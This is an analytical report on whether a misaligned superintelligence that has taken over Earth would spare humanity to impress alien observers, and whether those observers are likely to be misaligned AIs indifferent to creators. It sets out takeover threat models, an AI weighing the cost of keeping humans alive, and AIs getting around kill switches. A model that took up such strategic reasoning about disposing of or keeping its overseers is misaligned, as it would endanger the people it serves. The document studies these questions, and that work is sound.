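# Whether the likeliest alien observers are themselves misaligned AIs, indifferent to how creators are treated

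## Why an AI might spare its creators for an audience, and who the audience may be

The reputational argument is that an artificial intelligence has a selfish reason to spare the species that built it, because observers elsewhere in the universe may later reward it for doing so or punish it for not doing so. Writers on AI safety devised the argument for a case in which humanity builds a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is better than people at everything and acts on goals its creators didn't intend. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is indifferent to people. Such a machine might kill everyone because people could try to switch it off, and because their bodies and their planet are matter it could use. The possibility of reward or punishment from observers would give it a reason to spare people even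 if it cared about no one.

The argument that an AI might spare its creators because aliens could be watching is weakest in its assumptions about those aliens. If humans find it hard to build an AI that shares their goals, aliens presumably do too, so the powers that an AI from Earth might one day meet could mostly be machines that escaped their own makers' control. It is far from obvious why such machines would hold the same conduct against a newcomer, and they might even think better of it for that.

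### The argument step by step

A superintelligence that has just taken control of Earth cannot tell whether other civilizations exist, how far away they are, or how they reason. The absence of visible aliens is weak evidence that none exist. On the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, for instance, fast-spreading civilizations may exist whose light has not yet reached Earth. The argument works even if there are no aliens, as long as the AI cannot rule them out and expects to last long enough for the question to matter.

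An AI might also spare humanity to keep its options open, since it could still kill everyone later but could not easily bring them back. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), an open letter meant chiefly for an unfriendly AI to read early in its growth, relies heavily on this argument. It says that the AI's picture of the universe will change as it learns, and that it may discover a use for people that it cannot yet see. A similar letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023), considers whether the AI could kill humanity now and rebuild it later. It replies that resurrection could take more resources than preservation, and that aliens who had picked up Earth's old radio signals might be able to tell survivors from replacements.

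All this gives an AI a reason to delay getting rid of humans, but not to spare them permanently. A reader who replied to Miller and colleagues in the role of a maximizer granted that it would probably keep humans around while it worked out its best strategy, but warned them not to expect its uncertainty to protect them for long. An argument for lasting restraint also has to account for what the AI stands to lose and gain.

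An AI with the resources of many stars would probably need only a tiny share of them to keep one species alive; Turchin suggests a budget of one millionth of what the AI owns. In return, an alien power that meets the AI may treat it better. That power must decide whether to trade with the AI, share territory with it, or treat it as a threat. Living creators are some evidence that the AI can hold back and put up with weaker neighbours. A dead species is evidence of the opposite, and the AI cannot undo the extinction. So the AI multiplies the chance that it will ever face an observer, the chance that the observer minds what happened to the creators, and the value of that observer's goodwill. If the product exceeds the value of the resources needed to sustain humanity, a thoroughly selfish AI keeps humanity alive. It need not keep humanity free or happy unless observers look for that too.

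An observer here is any agent outside Earth's civilization that could learn how an AI treated its creators and respond. This report assumes that observers can do both. Distance and faked evidence are real obstacles, but the objection is about what observers want, so it would stand even if they all had a perfect record of events on Earth.

### How much depends on the AI's decision theory

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice rational, and the strength of the reputational argument varies with the answer.

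Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. An AI that follows this theory spares humanity only as long as it expects a benefit from doing so, such as an alien power's goodwill.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. Sparing humanity could be good news if restrained AIs tend to do well among other civilizations, but so could destroying it if ruthless AIs are the ones that tend to survive.

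An agent that follows functional decision theory, or the closely related updateless decision theory, chooses as though it were deciding what every agent with the same decision procedure will do. An AI that reasons this way may spare its creators because it prefers to live in a universe where AIs like itself show restraint.

The argument has force for causal reasoners as well as for functional and updateless ones. Once observers can learn how an AI treated its creators and act on what they learn, its reputation is an ordinary effect of its conduct, much like that of a firm that pays its suppliers on time, so a causal reasoner has good reason to count it. The objection that the most likely observers are indifferent to how creators are treated therefore doesn't depend on which decision theory is correct. The exception is whatever an AI hopes to gain because distant AIs reason as it does. This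 gain doesn't require an observer, so it doesn't depend on what observers care about.

### Who is watching

Turchin expects many of the observers to be machines, and uses a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker to explain why they matter. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if the driver expects to be paid in town, but once there the man has no selfish reason to pay. Humanity is like the driver, because it creates the AI and cannot make it repay the debt afterwards. Onlookers give the hitchhiker a reason to pay, since cheating his rescuer would show them how he handles a debt. Turchin argues that alien AIs might similarly trust an AI less in later deals if they learned it had betrayed its creators. He also sketches a pact in which aliens are a third party and treat the preservation of human values as evidence of the AI's benevolence, and suggests that an AI might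 keep some humans as an asset to trade with alien AIs. More speculatively, he raises the possibility that aliens are already in the Solar System, watching without interfering, as keepers watch a zoo.

Being observed gives an AI a reason to spare its creators if the observer would disapprove of it not doing so. An alien AI that did not spare its own creators may not disapprove, so Turchin is too quick when he writes at one point that the only thing needed from a hypothetical alien AI is the possibility that it is observing.

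Miller and colleagues suggest that the aliens may be a more sympathetic audience of evolved biological creatures, to whom surviving humans could serve as ambassadors and as proof that the AI respects biological life. Some might be distant relatives of humans, if simple life spread from one planet to several. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025), a reworking of that letter, keeps the passage and adds that good treatment may signal trustworthiness "regardless of substrate", meaning whether the aliens are biological or machines. But it offers no separate reason why a machine should interpret the signal as an evolved creature would.

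The difference between these two audiences came up again over a proposal to recruit an audience by radio. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and avturchin, 2025; avturchin is Turchin's username) suggests a broadcast asking aliens to favour any AI that has treated its creators well, and promising that humans will do the same for AIs the aliens create. The targets would include the Andromeda galaxy, because an AI would then have to wait some five million years for the signal's round trip before concluding that nobody was there. One reader responded that the aliens had presumably all passed their own singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, thousands to millions of years ago. The reply was that perhaps they had judged AI too dangerous and stopped short. The counterargument was that all of them, out of possibly millions of civilizations, would have had to stop.

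If that retort is right, a plea on behalf of creators will mostly reach their successors, meaning whatever holds power in a civilization after it builds superintelligence. A successor may be an AI aligned with its creators, a misaligned AI, or the creators themselves in some changed form. Whether restraint on Earth impresses anyone depends a good deal on which of these is observing.

### The objection in four claims

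The worry that the observers may themselves be misaligned is nearly as old as the appeals to them. Turchin discusses an online proposal that an AI should behave well because a benevolent superintelligence may already dominate the universe, and remarks that the reasoning could go wrong if the AI concludes that a rogue AI dominates it instead. The reader who played the maximizer asked Miller and colleagues why other unfriendly AIs would consider it less trustworthy. Even a defender of the reputational argument can concede that an AI would have much less strategic reason to keep humans alive if it checked its alien counterpart and found it misaligned and indifferent to the fate of creators. The defender can reply that the AI will seldom be able to check safely, so it must hedge against the chance that the other AI is aligned and would object to how it treated its creators.

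In full, the objection consists of four claims:

1. Most successors are misaligned AIs.
2. Most observers are therefore misaligned AIs.
3. Misaligned AIs are indifferent to how another AI treated its creators.
4. Sparing its creators therefore earns an AI nothing, or costs it standing.

This argument combines four claims, and each can be true while the next is false. People tend to hear them as a single thought, which makes the argument sound more convincing. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together only about a 40% chance. The conclusion could still be true for an unrelated reason, so 40% is not the probability that sparing humanity is pointless.

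The share of alien observers that are misaligned AIs may differ from the share of civilizations that end up under one, because a civilization's successor observes nobody if it destroys itself or never looks beyond its own star. Suppose that a hundred civilizations build superintelligence and ninety end up under a misaligned AI. If nine of those ninety AIs spread between the stars, and so do all ten of the other civilizations' successors, an AI from Earth faces nine misaligned observers and ten of other kinds. These numbers are invented, and the difference could also go the other way. If misaligned AIs are more likely to spread than other successors, they make up more than 90 percent of the observers in this example.

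Even if nearly all observers are misaligned AIs, they may not be indifferent to how creators are treated. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers intended, whatever those goals are. It could end up with a crude attachment to living things, or with a rule about repaying debts that nobody meant to give it. If its makers were cruel, its goals might be better than the ones they intended. One can reply that most possible goals have nothing to do with creators, so indifference is the natural default. This reply has force, but it depends on a claim about how AIs come by their goals, which doesn't follow from the definition of misalignment. Evidence that most observers are aligned would not be enough for the reputational argument either, because an AI perfectly aligned with its alien makers has their values, and they may not care what happened to a species on Earth.

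Observers that are indifferent to creators could still have a reason to care how another AI treated its own. A bank has no feelings about a borrower's previous lenders, but it reads the credit history because that helps predict whether the bank will be repaid. This interest is instrumental, meaning that it serves another goal. The third claim denies that misaligned AIs have terminal concern for creators, which would mean caring about them for their own sake. AIs could lack that concern entirely and still want to know how a stranger behaved when it held all the power. How much they would learn is open to dispute. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could consistently betray human property rights and respect those of other AIs. They add that AIs might be able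 to inspect one another's minds, which would make a track record less informative. If they are right, an AI's treatment of its creators may be a poor guide to how it would treat other AIs, but an observer's lack of sympathy for creators does not show that they are right.

Even if most alien observers are misaligned AIs that don't care how creators are treated, a few observers might care. Sparing its creators would take little of an AI's resources, so even a few such observers might be reason enough to do it.

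The fourth claim combines two outcomes, that sparing its creators earns the AI nothing and that it costs the AI standing with observers. The first requires only that observers ignore the sparing. For the second, some observers must hold it against the AI, perhaps because they see living creators as a sign of weakness or as a faction that might one day interfere with a deal. An observer that is indifferent in every respect would not do this. So even if the first three claims hold without exception, they remove at most the reward, leaving the AI without the resources it spent keeping humanity alive. To show that sparing them would also hurt the AI's standing, the objector has to find observers who prefer an AI that was ruthless to its creators, and then show that their disfavour would outweigh the goodwill of any observers who prefer one that spared them.

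## How often civilizations are replaced by misaligned AIs

The objection's first claim, that most successors are misaligned AIs, is about the misalignment rate, which is the fraction of civilizations building superintelligence whose successor is a misaligned AI. Nobody has seen an alien civilization, so every estimate of this rate rests on argument and the single example of Earth.

An older and better-known claim is that most alien minds are machines. Scientists and philosophers interested in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have defended it for decades. If they are right, an AI from Earth should expect most of the aliens it meets to be AIs. But the objection holds only if those AIs also escaped their makers' control, which this claim doesn't show.

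### The case that most alien minds are machines

The historian of science Steven Dick gives a detailed version of the argument in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). Stars like the Sun formed so early that the oldest civilizations could be between 1.7 and 8 billion years old. Dick argues that a technological civilization can last far longer than the century or so that humanity's has, and that over such periods culture changes a species much faster than natural selection does. Under what he calls the Intelligence Principle, this change favors greater intelligence, because a society that can improve its intelligence but holds back would put itself at risk. Genetic engineering can improve a brain only so far, so further improvement eventually requires artificial minds.

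Dick thinks that this change is almost certain to be complete within a thousand years of a civilization's first computers. If the machines then last a billion years, the biological phase takes up a millionth of the civilization's history, so he concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological. The figure depends heavily on the assumed billion years. If machine civilizations last a hundred thousand years on average, about one in a hundred is biological, though machines are still the great majority. The Intelligence Principle is a weaker point, because Dick extrapolates from trends on Earth and admits that social scientists have no accepted theory of how cultures evolve.

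Other writers reach the same conclusion more quickly. The astronomer Seth Shostak, in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), suggested that a species develops synthetic intelligence shortly after it invents communication technology. In his editorial *Introduction* (2017), he estimated that on Earth this takes a century or two from the invention of radio, and assumed that something similar happens elsewhere. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in the Nautilus essay *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), thinks the change may take only a few hundred years. She prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because a creature could also become superintelligent by enhancing its own brain. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio, in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, add that machines might last for billions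 of years, so a search for aliens would be very unlikely to catch a civilization in its short organic phase.

All of them generalize from Earth. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé explicitly appeals to the Copernican principle that Earth is nothing special. He argues that if AI here is on its way from narrow systems to a superintelligence that spreads through the galaxy, AI elsewhere has probably taken the same path.

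### From machines to misaligned machines

None of these arguments depends on how the machines came to power, and the futurists Dick draws on disagree about that. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanity's artificial offspring to usurp it, though he thought people could take pride in them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to scan their brains willingly and live on as software. The physicist Frank Tipler thought intelligent machines would improve human life and did not necessarily foresee a takeover. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who wrote about extraterrestrial intelligence in 1966, warned that any society developing highly intelligent automata would have to accept complete domination by them. They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping its automata less intelligent than itself and regularly destroying them or clearing their memories.

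In Kurzweil's future, the machines are the creators themselves in changed form, and nobody has lost control. An astronomer on a distant planet might still count it as a machine civilization, along with Moravec's and MacGowan and Ordway's futures.

Dick says that what postbiological minds would do with their intelligence is a "value question", as it is for humans. He mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, some of which roam the galaxy trying to do good, and Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which search it for life to destroy. He notes that dark purposes might come from a machine's own development or from its makers' programming; a Berserker that kills because its makers programmed it to is an aligned AI.

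Schneider treats the control of superintelligence as an unsolved problem. She hopes researchers will solve it and notes that many fear they cannot, but her case for postbiological aliens doesn't depend on whether they do. She suggests that some early superintelligences may have designs loosely based on biological brains and keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction. Rees and Livio think that humans could not understand the motives of such machines, but that the machines need not be aggressive, since natural selection would no longer be shaping them.

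Naudé regards alien AI as a threat to humanity because civilizations compete for finite resources and cannot be sure of one another's intentions. These reasons apply equally to an AI that serves its makers faithfully.

Even if 999,999 in a million civilizations are machines, anywhere from zero to 999,999 of them could be misaligned. The objector also needs a premise about how often the change from biology to machines goes against the creators' wishes.

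### Which civilizations count

A civilization that reaches the computer age can have one of four histories:

1. It builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, or its members become superintelligent themselves.
2. It builds a superintelligence that does not share its goals, and the AI takes over.
3. It never builds superintelligence, because it cannot or because it decides not to.
4. It dies out first, perhaps through a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

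The misalignment rate can differ greatly from the share of civilizations replaced by misaligned AIs, because it leaves out civilizations that die out first or never build superintelligence. Suppose that out of a hundred civilizations, thirty die out first, ten never build superintelligence, forty lose control to a misaligned AI, and twenty end up with an aligned one. Misaligned AIs have then replaced 40 percent of civilizations, but they are two thirds of all successors. These numbers are invented, though the thirty has a loose precedent in the philosopher John Leslie's estimate, which Dick cites, that human civilization has a 70 percent chance of lasting another five centuries.

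Civilizations that decide against superintelligence could be sympathetic observers, but they may not last. In 2022 Nate Soares gave odds of four to one that aliens, or an alien-built AI, would eventually overpower a humanity that somehow never built superintelligence.

The rate also depends on how far an AI must depart from its makers' intentions to count as misaligned. On a broad definition, an AI is misaligned if it takes permanent control and does anything other than exactly what its makers wanted, even if the result is close. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines misaligned takeover more narrowly. The AIs must egregiously go against their developer's intentions, no other human group may be controlling them, and they must seize effectively all power. He excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share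 of power.

The strict standard makes it easier to argue that most successors are misaligned, but harder to argue that misaligned successors are indifferent to how creators are treated, because many of them would have nearly the values their makers intended. An objector has to use the same standard for both claims.

### Reasons to expect a high rate

Misaligned AIs will often replace civilizations if alignment is inherently hard, rather than hard because of human failings. Schneider points out that foolproof moral principles are difficult to program, and that a superintelligence could rewrite its program or get around a kill switch. Any species would face these problems. Even *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay that defends the reputational argument, accepts that alien AIs may therefore be misaligned too (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

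Competition would make success rarer still. If Dick's Intelligence Principle is correct, a nation that wanted to spend centuries making AI safe could lose to a rival on the same planet that didn't wait. Soares thinks the winners of such a race will probably be the developers who do whatever makes an AI intelligent soonest. He expects this kind of training to give AIs goals even further from human ones than the goals evolution gives aliens.

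A cautious species also has to stay cautious for a very long time. Suppose it puts off building superintelligence but runs a 1 percent risk each century that somebody builds a misaligned one. After ten thousand years, there is a 63 percent chance that somebody has. The species can avoid this only by building an aligned superintelligence or by keeping the risk per century very close to zero.

### Reasons to expect a lower rate

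Although Soares is pessimistic about Earth, he guessed in 2022 that only a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He called this a wild guess, based on a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard". By the time they reach humanity's level of technology, some species may be more intelligent than humans, think more coherently or coordinate better. One such advantage might be enough to avoid this outcome. A species with a hive mind, for example, wouldn't need to rush to build AI.

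Soares also estimated who would end up controlling humanity's part of the universe if humans never built superintelligence. He gave a 50 percent chance to aliens that had evolved, 30 percent to misaligned AIs built by aliens, and 20 percent to humans. Misaligned AIs therefore account for three-eighths of the probability he gave to aliens and their AIs. Soares called such numbers unstable and off the cuff, and they shouldn't carry much weight. But they show that someone can think alignment is hard enough to doom humanity and still reject the claim that most successors are misaligned.

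Soares's one third is a share of all technologically advanced species, not only of those that build superintelligence. If half of all such species never build it, the same guess implies a misalignment rate of two thirds among those that do. He probably doesn't have this in mind, because he finds it implausible that humanity would never build superintelligence.

Greenblatt makes the more modest claim that some powerful beings very likely care about things like human survival. He thinks that even if alignment is very hard, there may well be more competent aliens or AIs that care a small amount. This is compatible with a very high misalignment rate. At a rate of 99 percent, about ten of every thousand civilizations that build superintelligence would still keep control of it. Greenblatt's claim therefore doesn't refute the objector's claim about most cases, but it does count against extending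 that claim to all of them.

One argument against the hope that aliens are cleverer than humans is that evolution is slow and technology is fast, so a species will tend to invent computers soon after it becomes clever enough to do so. This seems to have happened on Earth, and most aliens may likewise be only just clever enough. The argument applies less to temperament, since a species could be barely clever enough to build computers and still be patient or unusually united.

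### Whether civilizations fail together

The chance that every civilization fails to align its AIs depends on whether their fates are independent. If a hundred civilizations each have an independent 90 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 38,000. But suppose there is a 90 percent chance that alignment is too hard for anyone, and a 10 percent chance that everyone can do it. Each civilization still has a 90 percent chance of failing, but the chance that all of them fail is also 90 percent.

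Soares raised a similar possibility in a debate about mutual insurance, in which civilizations that keep control of their AI would reward misaligned AIs elsewhere for sparing their creators. He thought there was a decent chance that failures among the insured civilizations would be "hypercorrelated". Much of the probability he gives to human extinction comes from cases in which a far more competent civilization could handle alignment but Earth is nowhere near able to. If Earth pooled with aliens that look just as doomed, they would probably fail too, so the pool would be little better than one made up of alternative versions of human history.

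This is consistent with his guess that only a third of species fail, because he is talking about civilizations that resemble Earth's. The misalignment rate could be near 100 percent for impatient and divided species, and low for the rest. An AI from Earth would then need to know how common species like humans are, which it could not learn by studying humans.

### What an AI could infer from its own creators' failure

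A misaligned AI that has taken over Earth has evidence that people today lack, because it knows that one civilization has failed to align its AI. How much this should change its estimate of the misalignment rate depends on what it believed before.

Suppose it starts with a uniform prior, considering every rate *r* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its mean estimate is 1/2. Any given civilization fails with probability *r*, so by Bayes' theorem one failure weights each value of *r* in proportion to its size. The probability density, which was 1 everywhere, becomes 2*r*. The new mean is the integral of 2*r*² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

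Now suppose that the AI has only two hypotheses and gives them even odds. Either alignment is hard for everyone and the rate is 0.99, or alignment is manageable and the rate is 0.2. The expected rate is then about 0.6. The failure on Earth was much more likely if the rate is 0.99, so learning of it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50 percent to about 83 percent, and the expected rate to about 0.86.

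Both results follow from one formula:

new mean = old mean + (variance of *r* ÷ old mean)

An AI that was already sure of the failure rate learns nothing from its creators' failure, because its prior has zero variance. An AI learns a great deal if it thought civilizations would mostly succeed together or fail together, because its prior then has a large variance. The mean of its updated distribution is also the probability that a second civilization fails, given that the first one did. The more strongly an AI believes that failures are correlated, the more its own origin should convince it that other AIs are misaligned.

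This calculation treats Earth as a civilization that was picked at random and then failed. The AI might object that it could never have found anything else, since a different AI would be doing the reasoning if humanity had succeeded. The disagreement is about the AI's reference class, the set of observers from which it should consider itself randomly drawn. If the class contains only misaligned AIs, the AI was certain to find that its creators had failed, so their failure tells it nothing about the failure rate. Its estimate then stays at 1/2 in the first example and about 0.6 in the second.

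Philosophers have not settled how to choose a reference class, and *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* leaves open how such reasoning should affect an AI's expectations about other civilizations. An alien with the same uniform prior who happened to pick out Earth and watched humanity fail would raise its estimate to 2/3. Oddly, the narrow class would require the AI to stay at 1/2 even if it knew everything the alien knew.

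The AI will also know how its creators failed, which could matter more than the fact that they did. Suppose that one civilization in five is reckless, whether or not alignment is hard for everyone, and that if the failure rate is 0.2, it is because only the reckless fail. If the AI's creators were reckless, they were almost certain to fail under either hypothesis, so the expected rate stays at about 0.6. If they were careful and still failed, the AI can rule out the lower rate and should expect 99 percent of other civilizations to have failed.

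The reputational argument matters only if humanity loses control, so the relevant estimate is the one an AI would hold afterward. Someone who today puts the misalignment rate at 0.6, for the reasons in the second example, should expect a misaligned AI with the same prior to put it as high as 0.86. This strengthens the objection, because the AI deciding whether to spare humanity may be more convinced than people are now that the other successors are misaligned.

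People today have only one case to study, Earth, and its outcome is undecided. As of December 2026, nobody is known to have lost control of the planet to a superintelligence. Existing AI systems do sometimes deceive people or overstep their instructions, and developers have only imperfect ways of preventing it. But a civilization that keeps control of its AIs would probably see some of the same trouble in its early systems. Suppose that 95 percent of the civilizations that will lose control see such behaviour early on, and so do 80 percent of those that will keep it. Someone who gave Earth an even chance of losing control should then raise that estimate only to about 54 percent after seeing the behaviour, and should change their estimate for alien civilizations by less than that.

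## Which civilizations end up as observers

An AI that knew the exact misalignment rate would still not know which civilizations it was likely to meet. Most languages have few speakers, yet a random stranger probably speaks one of the major ones. Similarly, civilizations that hold more space for longer have more chances to run into an AI from Earth, so the typical observer is large and still exists, even if the typical civilization is small and died out long ago.

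The weight of any group of civilizations among the observers is roughly a product:

weight = number of civilizations × territory of each × chance of lasting × chance of watching newcomers

The misalignment rate bears only on the number. Territory can make the largest difference, since one civilization may hold a single planet and another a million galaxies. (It is no guide to one special kind of observer, the builders of a simulation in which the AI may be living.)

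### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of how much space aliens hold. They call a civilization grabby if it expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and loses none of it except to another grabby civilization. Their model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, how common grabby civilizations are, and how fast they expand.

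How quickly the chance of advanced life rises over time depends on the number of "hard steps" in evolution, changes so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet needs *n* of them, its chance of completing them all by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. Biologists use the same formula for cancer, where a cell must acquire several rare mutations. Hard steps should divide a planet's habitable period into roughly equal gaps. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, which suggests twelve or thirteen steps, but complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests only four. Hanson and colleagues settle on a power of 6 and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. With a power of 6, doubling the time available makes advanced life 64 times as likely.

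Hanson and colleagues estimate how common grabby civilizations are by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. They conclude from the lack of visible aliens that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. Civilizations that expanded slowly would appear in the sky as altered regions far larger than the full moon. Aliens that spread at close to the speed of light arrive soon after their light does, so a species they haven't yet reached will probably see no sign of them.

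Given these inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The earliest civilizations tend to become the largest, while later ones fill the gaps between them.

Every grabby civilization presumably starts as a quiet one, and most quiet ones may never change. Suppose there are a thousand quiet civilizations for each grabby one, and each quiet one lasts a million years. The typical civilization is then small and short-lived, but the rare grabby ones hold nearly all the territory. An AI spreading out from Earth would find mostly ruins of the quiet civilizations and would meet the grabby ones at full strength. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about variety in *Once we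 can see them, it’s too late*: if even one of a million very different alien civilizations had spread across a billion light-years, people would have noticed.

The astronomer David Kipping, whom Hanson quotes in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, objects that nobody knows whether the model's hard-steps account is true. The model appeals partly because it explains why humans appeared so early, even though the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years. Kipping thinks a much easier explanation is that planets around those stars can't support life. Hanson and colleagues had considered this, and thought it would work only if almost no planets around small stars could support life, including any ocean worlds.

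Treating humanity's date as a random draw is also contentious, because it counts every civilization once, whatever its population, and so takes a side in the dispute over reference classes. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk) reworks the model under several rival theories of how to reason about one's own place in the universe. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use one of these theories, but Cook could not reproduce the result that it implies grabby civilizations in humanity's future. Hanson defended the original analysis in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) offers a simpler model of expansion, on the grounds that critics can dismiss an elaborate one by finding a single doubtful assumption.

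These disputes affect how soon an AI from Earth would meet its neighbours and how far away they are. Weighting observers by territory requires only that some civilizations spread and others don't. But the model can't be used to estimate how many of the spreading civilizations are misaligned AIs, because it gives all of them the same speed. Hanson and colleagues also remark that individual motives are mostly irrelevant to the kind of selection they have in mind.

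### How speed and delay change the mix

Suppose that 80 percent of expanding civilizations are misaligned AIs, which spread at 0.9 of the speed of light, and that the rest spread at 0.8. Each fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. A misaligned AI therefore fills (0.9 ÷ 0.8)³, or about 1.42, times as much space as another civilization of the same age. The misaligned share of all occupied space is

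(0.8 × 1.42) ÷ (0.8 × 1.42 + 0.2) ≈ 0.85

The cube rule also holds after the spheres collide, provided that all civilizations start at the same time in random places, the first to arrive keeps what it finds, and nobody blocks anybody else's probes. The number of misaligned AIs close enough to have reached a given galaxy by a given time is proportional to how common they are and to the cube of their speed. The same is true of the other civilizations, so the odds on who gets there first are the same as before. Hanson's earlier paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies the same arithmetic to two waves of colonists from one origin, where a wave moving at 79 percent of the other's speed reaches about half the volume.

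A late start matters less than one might expect. A careful civilization that spends 10 million years thinking before a billion-year expansion ends up with 99 percent of the radius it could have had, and so with 97 percent of the volume. A thousand years of caution would cost it three millionths. Waiting can even pay for itself if it leads to better engines. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out that a probe which leaves late still arrives first if

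delay < distance × (1 ÷ old speed − 1 ÷ new speed)

with distance in light-years and speeds as fractions of the speed of light. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, a civilization makes up for a delay of 10 million years by raising its speed from 0.8 to about 0.807.

The speed of light also limits how much differences in speed can change the mix. If all expanding civilizations travel at between 75 and 100 percent of the speed of light, misaligned AIs that make up 80 percent of them will hold between 63 and 90 percent of the territory. To hold half the territory, the other 20 percent would have to travel about 1.6 times as fast as the misaligned AIs. Whether a successor spreads at all has a much larger effect, as in the earlier example, where only nine of ninety misaligned AIs left their home stars.

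This simple model leaves out a lot. Civilizations begin at different times, and a head start of 100 million years in a billion-year expansion increases volume by a third, nearly as much as the difference in speed does in the example. The universe is also expanding, so the most distant galaxies move out of reach. For an AI that meets its neighbours at their borders, surface area may be a better measure than volume. Surface area grows with the square of speed, which would make the misaligned share in the example about 84 percent.

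The model also assumes that nobody takes territory by force. Sandberg defends a similar assumption by pointing out that an advanced civilization could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would lose what it had spent on the attack. This wouldn't deter an invader that wanted to eliminate its neighbour for reasons other than taking its resources.

Differences in survival could shift the mix of observers for better or worse. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that violent civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent apocalyptic weapons, so those that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to be aggressive. If they were right, many of the worst observers would never exist. But their argument is about species with rival states. An aggressive species might build an AI that takes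 over before a war breaks out, and a single AI in control of a planet has no rivals there to fight. Self-destruction might therefore eliminate aggressive species but not the AIs they build.

### Silent rulers and watchers who never make contact

Grabby civilizations are visible by definition, but a civilization could spread just as far while leaving its territory looking untouched. It could let life evolve there and intervene only when a young civilization threatened to become a rival. Such a civilization might already control the space around Earth, much like the zoo keepers Turchin imagines. Hanson and colleagues assume that no such civilizations exist.

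An expansionist might have several reasons to keep quiet. It may fear stronger rivals that it hasn't detected. It may keep its settlements small and thinly spread so that they don't drift apart and fight one another. Or it may learn something from young civilizations that it would lose by interfering.

Aaronson's point counts against this picture, because a single faction that broke the rule would be visible for a billion light-years. A defender can reply that civilizations don't all have to agree to stay silent, since the earliest expansionist in a region could grow large enough to suppress loud newcomers and its own rebels. A harder problem is that a civilization capturing most of a star's light is easy to see, so staying hidden may mean doing without that energy. Whether this would slow it down depends on how much energy its fastest probes need.

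*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that if machines expand quietly, the lack of a visible frontier is weak evidence that nobody is expanding. It mentions a suggestion to search images of the Moon for alien artifacts. A statistical argument also favors silent rulers, because they allow more species like humans to arise than grabby civilizations do. A young species might therefore expect to find itself in a silent ruler's territory. This argument, too, depends on the choice of reference class.

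If silent rulers exist, they matter a great deal to an AI on Earth because it would face them now, while it is still weak, rather than in several hundred million years. They would also have tolerated a less powerful species for a long time, which is mildly encouraging. But a misaligned AI could leave Earth alone for selfish reasons, such as hiding or collecting information, and we could learn nothing about its creators from its silence.

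A watcher that never makes contact might see everything an AI does to its creators and do nothing about it, in which case its opinion would make no difference to the AI. Some civilizations may hardly be watching. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that old civilizations might be mostly dormant, waiting for the universe to cool, because the low temperatures of the far future would let them do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same resources. A dormant civilization could own a large territory and take little interest in newcomers beyond keeping them out of it.

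A civilization may therefore observe less than expected from the amount of space it holds. If misaligned AIs hold 85 percent of the territory but only one in ten watches newcomers, while half of the other civilizations do, misaligned AIs make up about 53 percent of the observers. But it is hard to see why the two rates would differ so much, since an AI that wants to keep its territory has reason to watch a growing neighbour, whatever it wants the territory for.

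### Whether expansion selects for certain values

If some values help a civilization spread, those values will be more common among observers than among successors in general. Someone who objects to the reputational argument might hope to show that ruthlessness is one of those values.

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) claims that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilizations with the most territory will tend to hold those values. An agent that wants to spread for its own sake will, other things equal, spread further than one that worries about polluting space. Buhler thinks the claim is trivially true and that the open question is how strong the effect is.

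He distinguishes selection between civilizations, in which the most expansionist ones gain the most territory, from selection within a civilization, in which its most expansionist members gain power over the rest. He expects selection within a civilization to be much stronger if values remain free to change, because the many agents inside one civilization have far more room to compete than a few civilizations that rarely meet.

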